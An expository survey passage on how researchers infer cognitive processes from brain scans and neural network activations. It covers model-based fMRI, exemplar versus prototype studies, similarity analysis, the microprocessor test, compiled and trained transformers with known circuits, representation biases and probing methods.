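Another reply is that researchers do not always need the brain to use the decoded information. Nathan and Del Pinal's associative laws require only a reliable sign of recollection, even if that sign plays no part in memory. This defence doesn't help researchers who claim that the decoded pattern is the representation the brain uses.

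### Quantities from fitted models

The labels in a decoding experiment usually come from instructions or stimuli. In model-based imaging, researchers instead look for an internal quantity derived from a theory. They write the theory as a mathematical model, fit it to people's choices and response times, and calculate how the quantity should change from moment to moment. This quantity, adjusted for the slow blood response, becomes a column of X in the equation Y = Xβ + ε. If a voxel's weight β for that column differs reliably from zero, its signal rises or falls with the quantity.

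The psychological theory ACT-R can be tested against brain activity because it implies when each of its components, such as memory retrieval, is busy and for how long. If practice shortens each retrieval from 0.8 to 0.4 seconds, the predicted response of a region linked to retrieval falls by roughly half, and a region whose response stays the same does not fit the prediction. Qin and colleagues used such practice effects when they first linked retrieval to the left prefrontal cortex.

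The two later studies tested this link under other demands on memory. Sohn and colleagues (2003) examined competition during retrieval, and Danker and colleagues (2008) examined controlled retrieval. *Common ground for behavioural and neuroimaging research* treats a link that has passed such tests as part of a larger theory that covers both the mind and the brain.

Forstmann and colleagues (2008) based their study of speed and accuracy on both a neural account and a psychological one. In the psychological account, a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold, then responds. If evidence arrives at 10 units per second, a threshold of 10 produces a response after one second, and a threshold of 6 after 0.6 seconds. Because the evidence is noisy, the lower threshold also leads to more errors. Response caution is the height of this threshold, which researchers can estimate from errors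 and response times.

The account of the brain concerns the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum. Their output normally inhibits lower parts of the brain, which prevents premature actions. When activity in the cortex begins to favour an action, it excites the striatum, which suppresses that inhibition and releases the action. Steady excitation from the cortex, mostly from the pre-supplementary motor area, is thought to help set how much evidence is needed to release an action.

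Forstmann and colleagues therefore predicted that activity in the basal ganglia and connected parts of the cortex would differ depending on whether people were told to be fast or careful. They concluded that the striatum and the pre-supplementary motor area facilitate decisions under time pressure. Rival accounts, which explain hurried decisions by a signal of urgency, predict different neural activity, so data like these can help researchers choose between accounts of how the brain implements caution.

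The experiment is a weaker test of the psychological theory, because the researchers assumed that a threshold exists. People told to hurry may also be more aroused, which could change activity without involving a threshold. A fitted model allows a more specific prediction, that activity in the striatum will change most in the people whose estimated thresholds fall most. Arousal could produce this pattern only if it varied from person to person in the same way.

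Most model-based studies use a single model and assume it is right. They can show where in the brain a quantity might be found, but to choose between two theories, researchers have to calculate the corresponding quantity from each.

### Exemplars and prototypes

Mack, Preston and Love (2013), in *Decoding the Brain's Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation*, used measurements of brain activity to test two theories of how people sort things into categories. According to exemplar theory, people decide whether a new animal is a dog or a cat by comparing it with the individual dogs and cats they remember. According to prototype theory, they compare it with summaries of what dogs and cats are typically like. Psychologists had debated the two theories for more than thirty years.

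Twenty volunteers learned to sort nine objects into two categories, five in category A and four in category B. They saw each object 20 times and were told after each answer whether it was correct. In the scanner, they then sorted the same nine objects and seven new ones, 18 times each, without this feedback.

Behaviour did not distinguish between the theories. Mack and colleagues fitted a model of each theory to each volunteer's answers during learning, and both models accurately predicted the answers volunteers gave in the scanner. One model fitted clearly better than the other for only one of the 20 volunteers.

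The models could still imply different steps before an answer. In both models, the chance of answering A depends on how similar the object is to what the person has stored about A, relative to what they have stored about B. The invented numbers below use the simplest version of this rule, in which the chance is the similarity to A divided by the sum of the similarities to A and B.

| Object and model | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Chance of answering A | Total similarity |
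|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1, exemplar | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 2.0 |
| Object 1, prototype | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% | 0.4 |
| Object 2, exemplar | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% | 0.8 |
| Object 2, prototype | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% | 0.8 |

Both models predict the same answers to both objects. But total similarity is lower for object 2 than for object 1 in the exemplar model, and higher in the prototype model. Mack and colleagues call this total "representational match" and looked for it in the scans.

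They calculated the match for each object and volunteer, using the settings that had best fitted behaviour. They then trained a program to predict the match from activity across the whole brain and tested it on data left out of the training. On average, the predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the exemplar model's values and 0.46 with the prototype model's. Their main measure was mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. By this measure, the exemplar model fitted the scans better in 13 volunteers, the prototype model in one and neither in six.

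The exemplar model might have done better only because it is more complex. To check this, Mack and colleagues simulated 5,000 voxels, of which 5 per cent followed one of the models and the rest were noise. The method identified the right model in each case, including when it was the simpler prototype model. In the real scans, the exemplar model also did better than a model with unnecessary parameters.

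Any decision between the models therefore depended on the scans. The bridging assumption was that if people categorise in the way a model describes, their brain activity will vary with that model's representational match. This doesn't require assigning a function to any region. Mack and colleagues reasoned from brain states to model states because, in their view, many brain states can produce the same mental state, but different mental states require different brain states. That principle is as safe as Brindley's hypothesis about vision, but it doesn't guarantee that the difference will appear in voxels or that representational match is the right quantity to look for.

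The volunteers may also not have used the information that can be decoded from their brain activity. After seeing each object 20 times, they probably remembered the objects individually. Their brain activity might reflect these memories even if they sorted the objects by comparing them with prototypes.

Mack and colleagues had some evidence against this. The exemplar model gives more weight to features that help separate the categories, and it matched the scans better than a version without such weights. The activity was therefore related to what people had learned to attend to. But memories of individual objects could also emphasise those features, even if people did not consult these memories when sorting.

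In *An Exemplar of Model-Based Cognitive Neuroscience*, Palmeri (2013) presented the study as showing how powerful the approach could be for testing theories. Mack and colleagues were more cautious about the debate itself, writing that one study could not resolve it and that prototypes might also explain part of the activity.

### Comparing tables of similarity

Representational similarity analysis compares a theory with brain activity without predicting the activity itself. Researchers measure how much the brain's responses to each pair of stimuli differ and put the results in a table. They then make a second table from the theory and calculate how well the two agree.

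Suppose a volunteer sees a red square, a blue square and a blue circle, and three voxels respond as follows:

| Stimulus | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Blue square | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Blue circle | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A common measure of the difference between two patterns is 1 minus their correlation. It is 0 for patterns that rise and fall together and 2 for exact opposites. The responses to the two squares have a correlation of 0.5, so they differ by 0.5.

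Now suppose one theory holds that people attend mainly to shape, so that a difference in shape counts as 3 and a difference in colour as 1. A rival theory reverses these weights. The comparison is then:

| Pair | Brain activity | Attention to shape | Attention to colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue square | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Blue square and blue circle | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Red square and blue circle | 2.0 | 4 | 4 |

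The brain column has a correlation of 1 with the shape column and about 0.14 with the colour column, so the activity fits the theory that people attend to shape. Three pairs are far too few for a real test, but nine stimuli give 36.

With this method, researchers do not need to know what any single voxel stands for. They can also compare two people, or a brain and a computer model, even if the two have different numbers of parts. They must still assume that stimuli which a mental process treats as alike produce similar activity, and that they have measured similarity in the right way. For example, doubling all three readings for the red square would leave every correlation unchanged, so this table would not show the change in response strength, even if it mattered to the process.

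Mack and colleagues used the method to find where the brain reflected attention to useful features. They compared tables from small spheres of voxels with tables of distances between objects, which they weighted by the attention that each volunteer's exemplar model implied. The tables agreed in the lateral occipital cortex, which helps people recognise objects, and in parts of the parietal and frontal lobes. A table based only on physical similarity matched activity only in the primary visual cortex, so the objects' appearance alone probably doesn't explain the agreement in the other areas. That agreement is weak evidence for exemplars in particular, because prototype models can also weight some features more than others.

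Marin Dujmović and colleagues have objected that different mechanisms can produce similar tables. In the example above, squares have corners and circles do not, so a region that responds strongly to corners and weakly to colour could produce the same table even if the volunteer paid no attention to shape. This resembles Anderson's problem with pictures and propositions. If a translation from one format to the other preserves all the distances between items, both produce the same table, and comparing tables cannot distinguish them.

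Researchers can reply by choosing stimuli for which the explanations make different predictions, though this works only for explanations that someone has thought of. In the example, they could add a red triangle, which has corners like the red square but a different shape. If the region responds to corners, its patterns for the triangle and the square should be more alike than its patterns for the square and a red circle.

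### Later studies of categories

Later experiments made the choice between exemplars and prototypes look less clear. In *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020) asked whether people form both. They taught 29 people to recognise two species of cartoon animal that varied in eight features. Every training animal differed from its species' prototype in two features, which encourages people to form prototypes. To encourage memory for individual animals as well, the researchers showed each one with its name and asked for no response. Volunteers took four tests during learning and a longer one at the end.

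In the final test, the prototype model best fitted the answers of 66 per cent of the volunteers. But during learning, people correctly sorted 83 per cent of the training animals and only 77 per cent of new animals that were just as far from the prototype, a difference the prototype model does not predict. The scans were also mixed, with activity related to both models during learning, in different regions, but only to the prototype model in the final test.

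Mack and colleagues may therefore have found evidence for exemplars partly because of the task they chose. They also did not test the possibility that people use both kinds of memory, which might explain the data better than either theory alone.

The brain regions involved have also varied. Blank and Bayer (2022), in *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations*, scanned people learning a single category of dot patterns. *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior* examined concept learning in autistic adolescents. The table lists where each study found activity related to each model.

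| Study | Exemplar model | Prototype model |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, during learning | Inferior frontal gyrus, lateral parietal cortex | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex, anterior hippocampus |
| Blank and Bayer | Visual areas, hippocampus | Visual areas, parietal areas |
| *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior* | Cuneus | Lateral occipital cortex, inferior parietal lobule, frontal pole |

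Parietal activity was related to exemplars in Bowman and colleagues' study but to prototypes in the other two, and the association also differed between studies for the hippocampus. These are large areas, and the tasks, volunteers and analyses differed, so the results need not contradict each other. But a researcher could not safely infer from parietal activity in a new experiment which kind of memory people were using. The comparison by Mack and colleagues avoided this problem because it used patterns from the whole brain and did not depend on a region having the same function in every task.

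### Predicting maps for new tasks

An encoding model predicts brain activity from a description of the task. This is the reverse of decoding, which predicts a mental process or a stimulus from brain activity. *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models*, for example, uses lists of processes as its task descriptions.

Five scientists rated 44 task conditions on 24 cognitive features, such as maintaining something in working memory, and 12 perceptual and motor features, such as responding with the left hand. The researchers divided the cortex into 1,000 regions and, for each volunteer, fitted a weight for each feature in each region. A region's predicted activity is the sum of its weighted features. If recognising written words adds 2 units to a region's activity and working memory adds 1, a new task that requires both should add 3 units.

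To test the model, the researchers fitted it to 42 conditions and predicted maps for the remaining two, repeating this for every possible pair. They checked whether each predicted map resembled the real map for its own condition more than the real map for the other. Both predictions were right in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. The predicted and real maps had an average correlation of 0.69. Because scans of the same person doing the same task vary, even a perfect model would have reached only about 0.80.

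Part of this success depends little on the lists, because the model could do fairly well by predicting an average map. When the researchers randomly gave each task another task's list, the correlation was still 0.54. Accuracy was also higher when the training data included an easier or harder version of the predicted task, but it stayed above 25 per cent without one.

The approach replaces assumptions about single regions with weights estimated from many tasks. It still depends on the experts' lists, and on the assumptions that everyone uses the same processes to perform a task and that the effects of those processes on activity are additive.

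The published results suggest that researchers would need very precise data to test two theories by comparing the maps their lists predict. The 12 features for perception and movement were enough to identify both maps in 60 per cent of cases, and adding all 24 cognitive features raised accuracy by only five percentage points. Psychologists often disagree about a single process, such as whether a judgment involves recollection, and changing one entry in a list of 36 might barely alter the predicted map. A poor prediction would also be hard to interpret. The researchers note that if "theory of mind", the ability to reason about other people's thoughts, predicted activity badly, the concept might be ill-defined, the experts might have assigned it to the wrong tasks, or the scans might have been too noisy.

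## Testing the methods on systems whose workings are known

When a classifier finds an unexpected pattern in someone's brain activity, researchers can't check the result directly, because nobody knows which processes the brain used. But they can test the same method on a machine they already understand. They have some reason to trust the method elsewhere if it finds the process the machine really uses, and reason to be careful if it misses that process or reports one that isn't there.

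Tests of this kind could also supply the rates needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. Suppose a method gives a positive result for a certain algorithm in 80 of 100 machines that use it, and in 10 of 100 machines that don't. A positive result then multiplies the odds that a machine uses the algorithm by eight. Poldrack had to estimate comparable rates for Broca's area from a database with coarse labels, whereas the people who built the machines know what each one does. Applying the figure of eight to a brain requires another bridging assumption, that the method's error rates are similar there.

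Scientists seldom have a known system to practise on when they adopt a new instrument. William Bechtel argues in *The Epistemology of Evidence in Cognitive Neuroscience* that they usually rely on instruments well before they understand them. A century after Camillo Golgi introduced his silver stain, nobody could explain why it colours only a few of the neurons in a sample, although this is what makes it useful. Bechtel thinks scientists judge a new technique mainly by whether its results are repeatable, form a definite pattern, agree with results from other techniques, and fit plausible theories.

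Repeatable results aren't enough to validate a method, since Gessell's imaginary Hermann had them when he located Kant's categories in the brain. Bechtel himself calls agreement with older techniques a minimal check, because scientists want a new instrument mainly for evidence that the older ones can't provide. They also often adjust the new technique until its results match the old ones. A machine with known workings allows a more independent check.

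### A radio and a microprocessor

The early examples were radios. Bechtel recalls Richard Gregory's 1968 warning that if removing a transistor makes a radio hum, it doesn't follow that the transistor's job was to suppress humming. In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether biologists could fix a radio using their usual methods. He imagined them collecting many identical radios, shooting metal particles at them, and noting which damaged part went with which fault.

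In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) thought a radio was too simple to stand in for a nervous system, so they chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Atari's early game console used an almost identical chip. Another team had photographed the 6502 under a microscope, traced its wiring and written a simulation accurate enough to run video games. The simulation gave Jonas and Kording the state of all 3,510 of the chip's transistors, or switches, at every moment.

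They treated three games as the chip's behaviours: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They simulated ten seconds of each, with nobody playing.

Engineers can explain this chip at every level. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead anyone towards this explanation.

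The researchers first disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors on the chip.)

The chip's transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders, and none is specialised for a game. A neuropsychologist might nevertheless conclude that some of the 186 were *Donkey Kong* transistors and others *Space Invaders* transistors. If damage to one part stops only the first game and damage to another stops only the second, the result is a double dissociation, which researchers often look for to show that two abilities depend on different processes. Jonas and Kording doubted that the results would generalise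 to other games.

The problem therefore affects studies of brain damage as well as recordings, but it doesn't affect every inference from damage. If a game still runs after a transistor is disabled, the game doesn't need that transistor, whatever the transistor does. Coltheart makes this safer kind of inference from patients who read "yacht" correctly despite damaged knowledge of word meanings.

### Recordings from the chip

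Neuroscientists often study a neuron's tuning, which is how its firing rate changes with some property of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a "spike" and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the pixel most recently displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the researchers knew that the five they presented had no direct role in setting it. The tuning probably arose because both brightness and the chip's activity changed from one stage of the game to another.

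"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also reports correlations among 64 of the chip's transistors. Most pairs were barely correlated, yet a model that assumed the transistors acted independently was badly wrong about how many would switch together. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in real neurons and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. But the transistors on this chip interact in a very simple way, so the pattern is not a reliable sign of any particular kind of interaction.

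Another analysis averaged the switching over patches of the chip, much as fMRI averages over neurons. The averages had rhythms that varied from patch to patch, with a mix of frequencies similar to the brain's. These rhythms were by-products of the computation, and no part of the chip used them to communicate.

Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, a method that tests whether past activity in one patch helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers, which store numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during *Pitfall*, and during *Donkey Kong* it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

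Finally, they reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six components. This method treats each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of a few shared signals and searches for the signals that best reproduce the recording. The researchers compared the six components with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two components followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. These findings were correct, but almost any program needs a clock and memory access, so the researchers learned little from them about how the chip runs a game.

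### Whether the chip was a fair test

The methods found some true facts about the chip, but they failed to meet Jonas and Kording's demanding standard, which was an account of how transistors form gates, gates form adders, and adders help to run programs. To meet Coltheart's challenge, data need only favour one theory over another. None of the analyses compared two theories of how the chip works, so the study is mainly evidence against trying to discover a theory by analysing recordings.

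Jonas and Kording accepted that better hypotheses would have helped. If they had known that the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. They thought the right structure would be reasonably easy to test once someone had proposed it. For example, some additions should set off a chain of carries in a chip that adds column by column, but not in one that looks up stored totals. A recording could therefore help decide between the two.

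Vilas and colleagues note that researchers had long thought listeners must divide speech into segments. Neuroscientists who had that operation in mind found it useful to study rhythms in groups of neurons. Jonas and Kording had learned almost nothing about the chip from its rhythms, but they had no hypothesis about what a rhythm might be for.

Another objection is that games are poor behaviours to explain. Every game uses adders, registers and memory, so asking which transistors produce *Donkey Kong* is like asking which part of the brain produces a tennis stroke. Bechtel quotes the neuroscientists Steven Petersen and Julie Fiez, who argued that the brain has no "tennis forehand area", because particular regions perform elementary operations rather than whole tasks. Jonas and Kording agreed that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one arithmetic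 operation throughout, but replied that neuroscientists have the same difficulty, since even simple laboratory tasks involve attention, perception and movement.

This reply is fair to much of neuroscience, but psychologists try to isolate processes by comparing closely matched conditions. The study of faces and houses kept the picture the same and changed only what people attended to. Jonas and Kording made no such comparisons, partly because they wanted to study the chip's natural behaviour, but they said custom programs might make them possible.

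Neurons vary in type, behave partly at random, and receive far more inputs than transistors do. Some of these differences should make the chip easier to understand than a brain. It has one kind of transistor, it is deterministic, and researchers can measure and alter every part of it. Jonas and Kording concluded that there was little reason to expect their methods to work better on brains.

The brain is better suited to these methods in one respect, since Jonas and Kording acknowledged that a large mammalian brain is far more specialised than the processor, and Roskies's general assumption relies on that specialisation. An adder in the processor contributes to every game, whereas some areas of the visual cortex respond mainly to faces or to places. The methods' failure on the processor therefore gives more reason to doubt their results for single neurons, or for regions that respond to many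 tasks, than for the most selective regions.

### Networks compiled from programs

Artificial networks make better test systems for interpretability methods, because researchers can build them with the same architecture as the networks they want to explain. Usually nobody knows which algorithm a trained network has learned, so nobody can check whether an explanation of it is correct. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) compared this to designing a microscope lens without a familiar object to look at. Their software, Tracr, converts a human-written program into the weights of a transformer.

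One of the programs given to Tracr calculates, at each position in a string of letters, what fraction of the letters so far are x's. Given "xacx", it marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr turns the marking step into a layer of ordinary units that works like a lookup table, and the averaging step into an attention layer that gives equal weight to every letter so far.

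In the compiled network, each letter's list of activations has 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. A researcher can test an interpretability method on the network by checking whether it finds the mark and the fraction in the right places and the right order.

A method could pass this test and still fail on an ordinary network, because most of a compiled network's weights are zero and each variable has its own place in the list. Networks that learn from data often seem to store more features than there are numbers in the list by letting features share directions, which researchers call superposition. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

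Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training them to use shorter lists of numbers. The program for counting x's still worked with six numbers instead of 14. With eight, the network mostly kept separate directions for the mark and the fraction, and discarded the information about which of the other letters had appeared. The researchers compared this training with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that keeps the directions in which activations vary most. The training kept what the program needed and discarded the rest, but PCA did not.

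One program sorts numbers by counting how many numbers are no larger than each one, then moving it to that place. The network compiled from this program stores the place as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the right slot. After compression, the network still sorted almost perfectly, but the average similarity between its layers' outputs and the original network's stayed at about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. Unexpectedly, the compressed network seemed to store the place as a single number.

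This made the compressed network less useful as a test, because the original program no longer described it exactly. The case also resembles Anderson's problem of two mental codes that produce the same behaviour. Here, however, the researchers could tell the codes apart by internal measurements, because they could read every activation and already knew what the original code looked like.

### Networks trained to contain a known circuit

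*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) presents 86 small, ordinary-looking transformers trained to follow known algorithms. Each was trained to contain a particular circuit, the set of parts and connections that performs a task. Most of the circuits come from Tracr programs. Another is a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed to explain how the language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to".

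To see how the training works, suppose a program adds a and b, then adds c. With inputs of 1, 2 and 3, the first sum is 3 and the output is 6. With inputs of 4, 5 and 6, the first sum is 9. If someone runs the program on 1, 2 and 3 but replaces the first sum with 9, the output should be 12. The researchers choose which part of the network should hold the first sum, make the same replacement there, and train the network to answer 12.

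An earlier version of this training stopped there, and parts outside the intended circuit could still affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also replaced the activations of those parts and trained the network to keep its answer at 6.

Gupta and colleagues then tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those that affect the output. Subnetwork probing learns which parts of the network it can switch off without harming performance. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients, which describe how the output would respond to very small changes. The other two methods were variants of subnetwork probing and edge attribution patching. They scored each method by how well it ranked connections inside the circuit above those outside.

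ACDC did clearly better than standard subnetwork probing. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74 per cent of the time. An earlier comparison, which mostly used circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two. Standard edge attribution patching did poorly, but a refined version showed no statistically significant difference from ACDC. No method was best on every network, and on one network every method except standard edge attribution patching beat ACDC.

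This ranking may be partly due to how the researchers built the networks. They trained them until the replacements worked perfectly, which left very small gradients, and they suggested that this might have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuits in such simple networks will not be reliable on large language models. But a method that fails here because the gradients are tiny might do better on a network with ordinary gradients.

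Gupta and colleagues accepted that the known circuits might not be entirely accurate either. When they replaced the activations of parts outside the circuit with values from other inputs, or with average values, the output hardly ever changed, but setting those activations to zero sometimes changed it a great deal. In one network, zeroing a typical part outside the circuit altered 75 per cent of the outputs. They also pointed out that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable, since it can put a network into a state it would never normally reach.

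Circuits that people find by hand may be a worse standard for testing these methods. In GPT-2, some parts outside the proposed sentence-completion circuit affected the answer more than some parts inside it.

Even a perfect score would show only that a method had found the right connections. In the example of a, b and c, a method could identify the parts that matter without revealing that one of them holds a + b. To learn which algorithm the network used, a researcher would still have to work out what each part represents.

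### Large signals and important ones

To find out what a part of a system represents, researchers often start with its largest signals. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann tested whether the size of a signal reflects its importance in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). They trained networks to report several facts about each input through separate outputs. The facts were unrelated to one another, and the networks learned nearly all of them to high accuracy, so each mattered equally to the task.

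In the simplest experiment, each input was a row of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one of these digits. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd or even. After training, the networks output both features without error on inputs that were not in the training data. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last layer before the output depended on each feature.

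Two features can be equally readable but account for unequal shares of the variation in a network's activity. Suppose one unit is at 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and another is at 1 or −1 depending on the hard feature. The output layer can read both features perfectly by checking whether each number is positive. But the first unit has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90 per cent of their combined variance.

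The real networks had a similar imbalance. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained more than 50 per cent of the variance and the hard feature only about 5 per cent. The network still used the hard feature. By shifting the activations along that feature's direction, the 2024 team could reverse the network's answers about it without changing its answers about the easy one. Reversing answers about the hard feature took a smaller shift than reversing answers about the easy one.

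One cause of the gap was the order in which the network learned the features. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to account for more of the network's activity. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature before the easy one, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

Another cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. To tell whether exactly one of two digits is a 1, it can check that at least one is a 1 and that they aren't both 1s. It can instead check for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first". The two methods produce different intermediate results, so much of the activity used to compute a hard feature may not track the feature itself. When the researchers taught the hard feature first and also counted every pattern in its input digits, the gap disappeared.

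Features present in 10 per cent of the training examples took up less of the activity than equally difficult ones present in half of them. In transformers that gave several answers in sequence, the features they reported earlier generally took up more of the activity than those they reported later.

The bias towards easy features sometimes reversed, so researchers can't correct for it as if it were fixed. In one experiment with images, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour, the easiest feature to learn, most strongly. Networks with extra connections that skip layers represented shape most strongly, although they too learned colour first.

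These results undermine the bridging assumption, shared by many methods, that larger signals matter more. In the experiment with 32 digits, the two largest principal components separated inputs by the easy feature alone. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network's accuracy remained perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components. Similarity analysis had the same weakness. It rated some pairs of networks that computed the same hard features as less alike than either was to a network that computed easy ones.

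The 2024 study suggests that sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers use to split activations into features, may have a similar bias. Researchers train them to reconstruct the activations as closely as possible, and missing a large signal adds more error than missing a small one.

The same concern applies to the scans that Mack and colleagues used to compare exemplar and prototype theory. Exemplar theory might have fitted the scans better only because memories of individual objects produce a larger signal than comparisons with a prototype. Nobody knows whether brains have the biases that Lampinen and colleagues found in networks. Brains probably learn by different rules than networks do, and a need to save energy may also affect how strongly they represent things.

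Giving every dimension equal weight, whatever the size of its signal, would not solve the problem. In the network with one easy and one hard feature, all but two dimensions of the last layer's activity had no effect on the answers, so such a method would mostly measure noise. Interventions can confirm that a signal matters, but researchers usually intervene on signals they have already found.

In principle, a system could have no easily readable signals. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each step produces another encrypted number, so someone without the key could record the whole calculation and learn almost nothing about it. These calculations are too slow for many practical uses, so pressure to compute efficiently may push brains and trained networks towards codes that are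 easier to read.

Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible and checking whether the known signals account for all of it. If a network can tell odd sums from even ones, but the signals found so far explain only its answers about a single digit, researchers know they have missed something. This check is easy for a network with two outputs but much harder for a person or a language model, because nobody has a complete list of what either can do.

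## Reading functions from a network's activations

Researchers can test whether a language model's activations carry information about one property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, without a complete list of what the model can do. They do this by training a probe, a classifier much like those used on brain scans. Around 2020, several teams worked out what a probe's accuracy does and doesn't show. They studied models much smaller than today's, but newer methods face the same problems.

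### What a probe's accuracy means

To train a probe for parts of speech, a researcher runs sentences through the network, records the activations for each word at one layer, and pairs them with the word's correct label. The researcher then trains the probe on these pairs, leaving the network's own weights unchanged, and measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses only weighted sums of the activations.

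A probe can reach high accuracy in two ways. The activations may separate nouns from verbs in a form that is easy to read. Or the activations may only identify each word, and the knowledge of grammar may be in the probe, which has learned from its training labels that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could learn by itself. They studied ELMo, an early language model, using 45 part-of-speech labels. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

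| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the random labels nearly as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. A probe of this size was also tested on a harder task, finding which other word each word depends on grammatically. It scored 92.3 per cent on that task and 93.0 per cent on the control.

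Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one seems to represent a property best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes it easier to tell words apart.

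Other researchers thought the control task was a poor comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that scored 74 per cent on a control task was the least selective in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests in the study suggested that it was the most selective. The researchers questioned the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Their objection is reasonable because each random label depends on the word, which the network's activations help to identify.

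Researchers still use control tasks but now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will let it recover an answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls.

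*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property. But a network can encode a property without using it.

### Properties a network does not need

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this by making a property useless during training. The networks read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For one version of the task, the researchers kept only pairs with both main verbs in the past tense, leaving 69,652 for training. Since tense never varied, it could not help a network choose an answer. The researchers trained a second set of networks on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

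Probes could read tense about equally well whether tense had been useless or had varied. For one design of network, accuracy was 82.8 per cent in the first case and 82.9 per cent in the second, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probes could not have relied on memorised words, because the researchers tested them on verbs that were not in the probes' training data.

Most of the information about tense was already in the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at a network's input. The researchers had started with embeddings that another team had trained on other text. When they used random embeddings instead, probe accuracy for the same network design was about 61 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for trained ones.

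This undermines the bridging assumption that a network uses whatever a probe can read from it. The result may apply less strongly to language models trained to predict text, because tense and most other properties of a sentence help predict the next word. But a property that is useful for some predictions can play no part in the one a researcher is studying.

### Removing what a probe reads

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses a property by removing it from the activations, a method they called *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, then deleted the directions the probe relied on. For example, if a probe reads tense from the first number in the activations (3, 1), deleting that direction leaves (0, 1). They trained another probe on what was left and repeated the process until no probe did better than always choosing the most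 common label. They then measured how well the network could still predict words.

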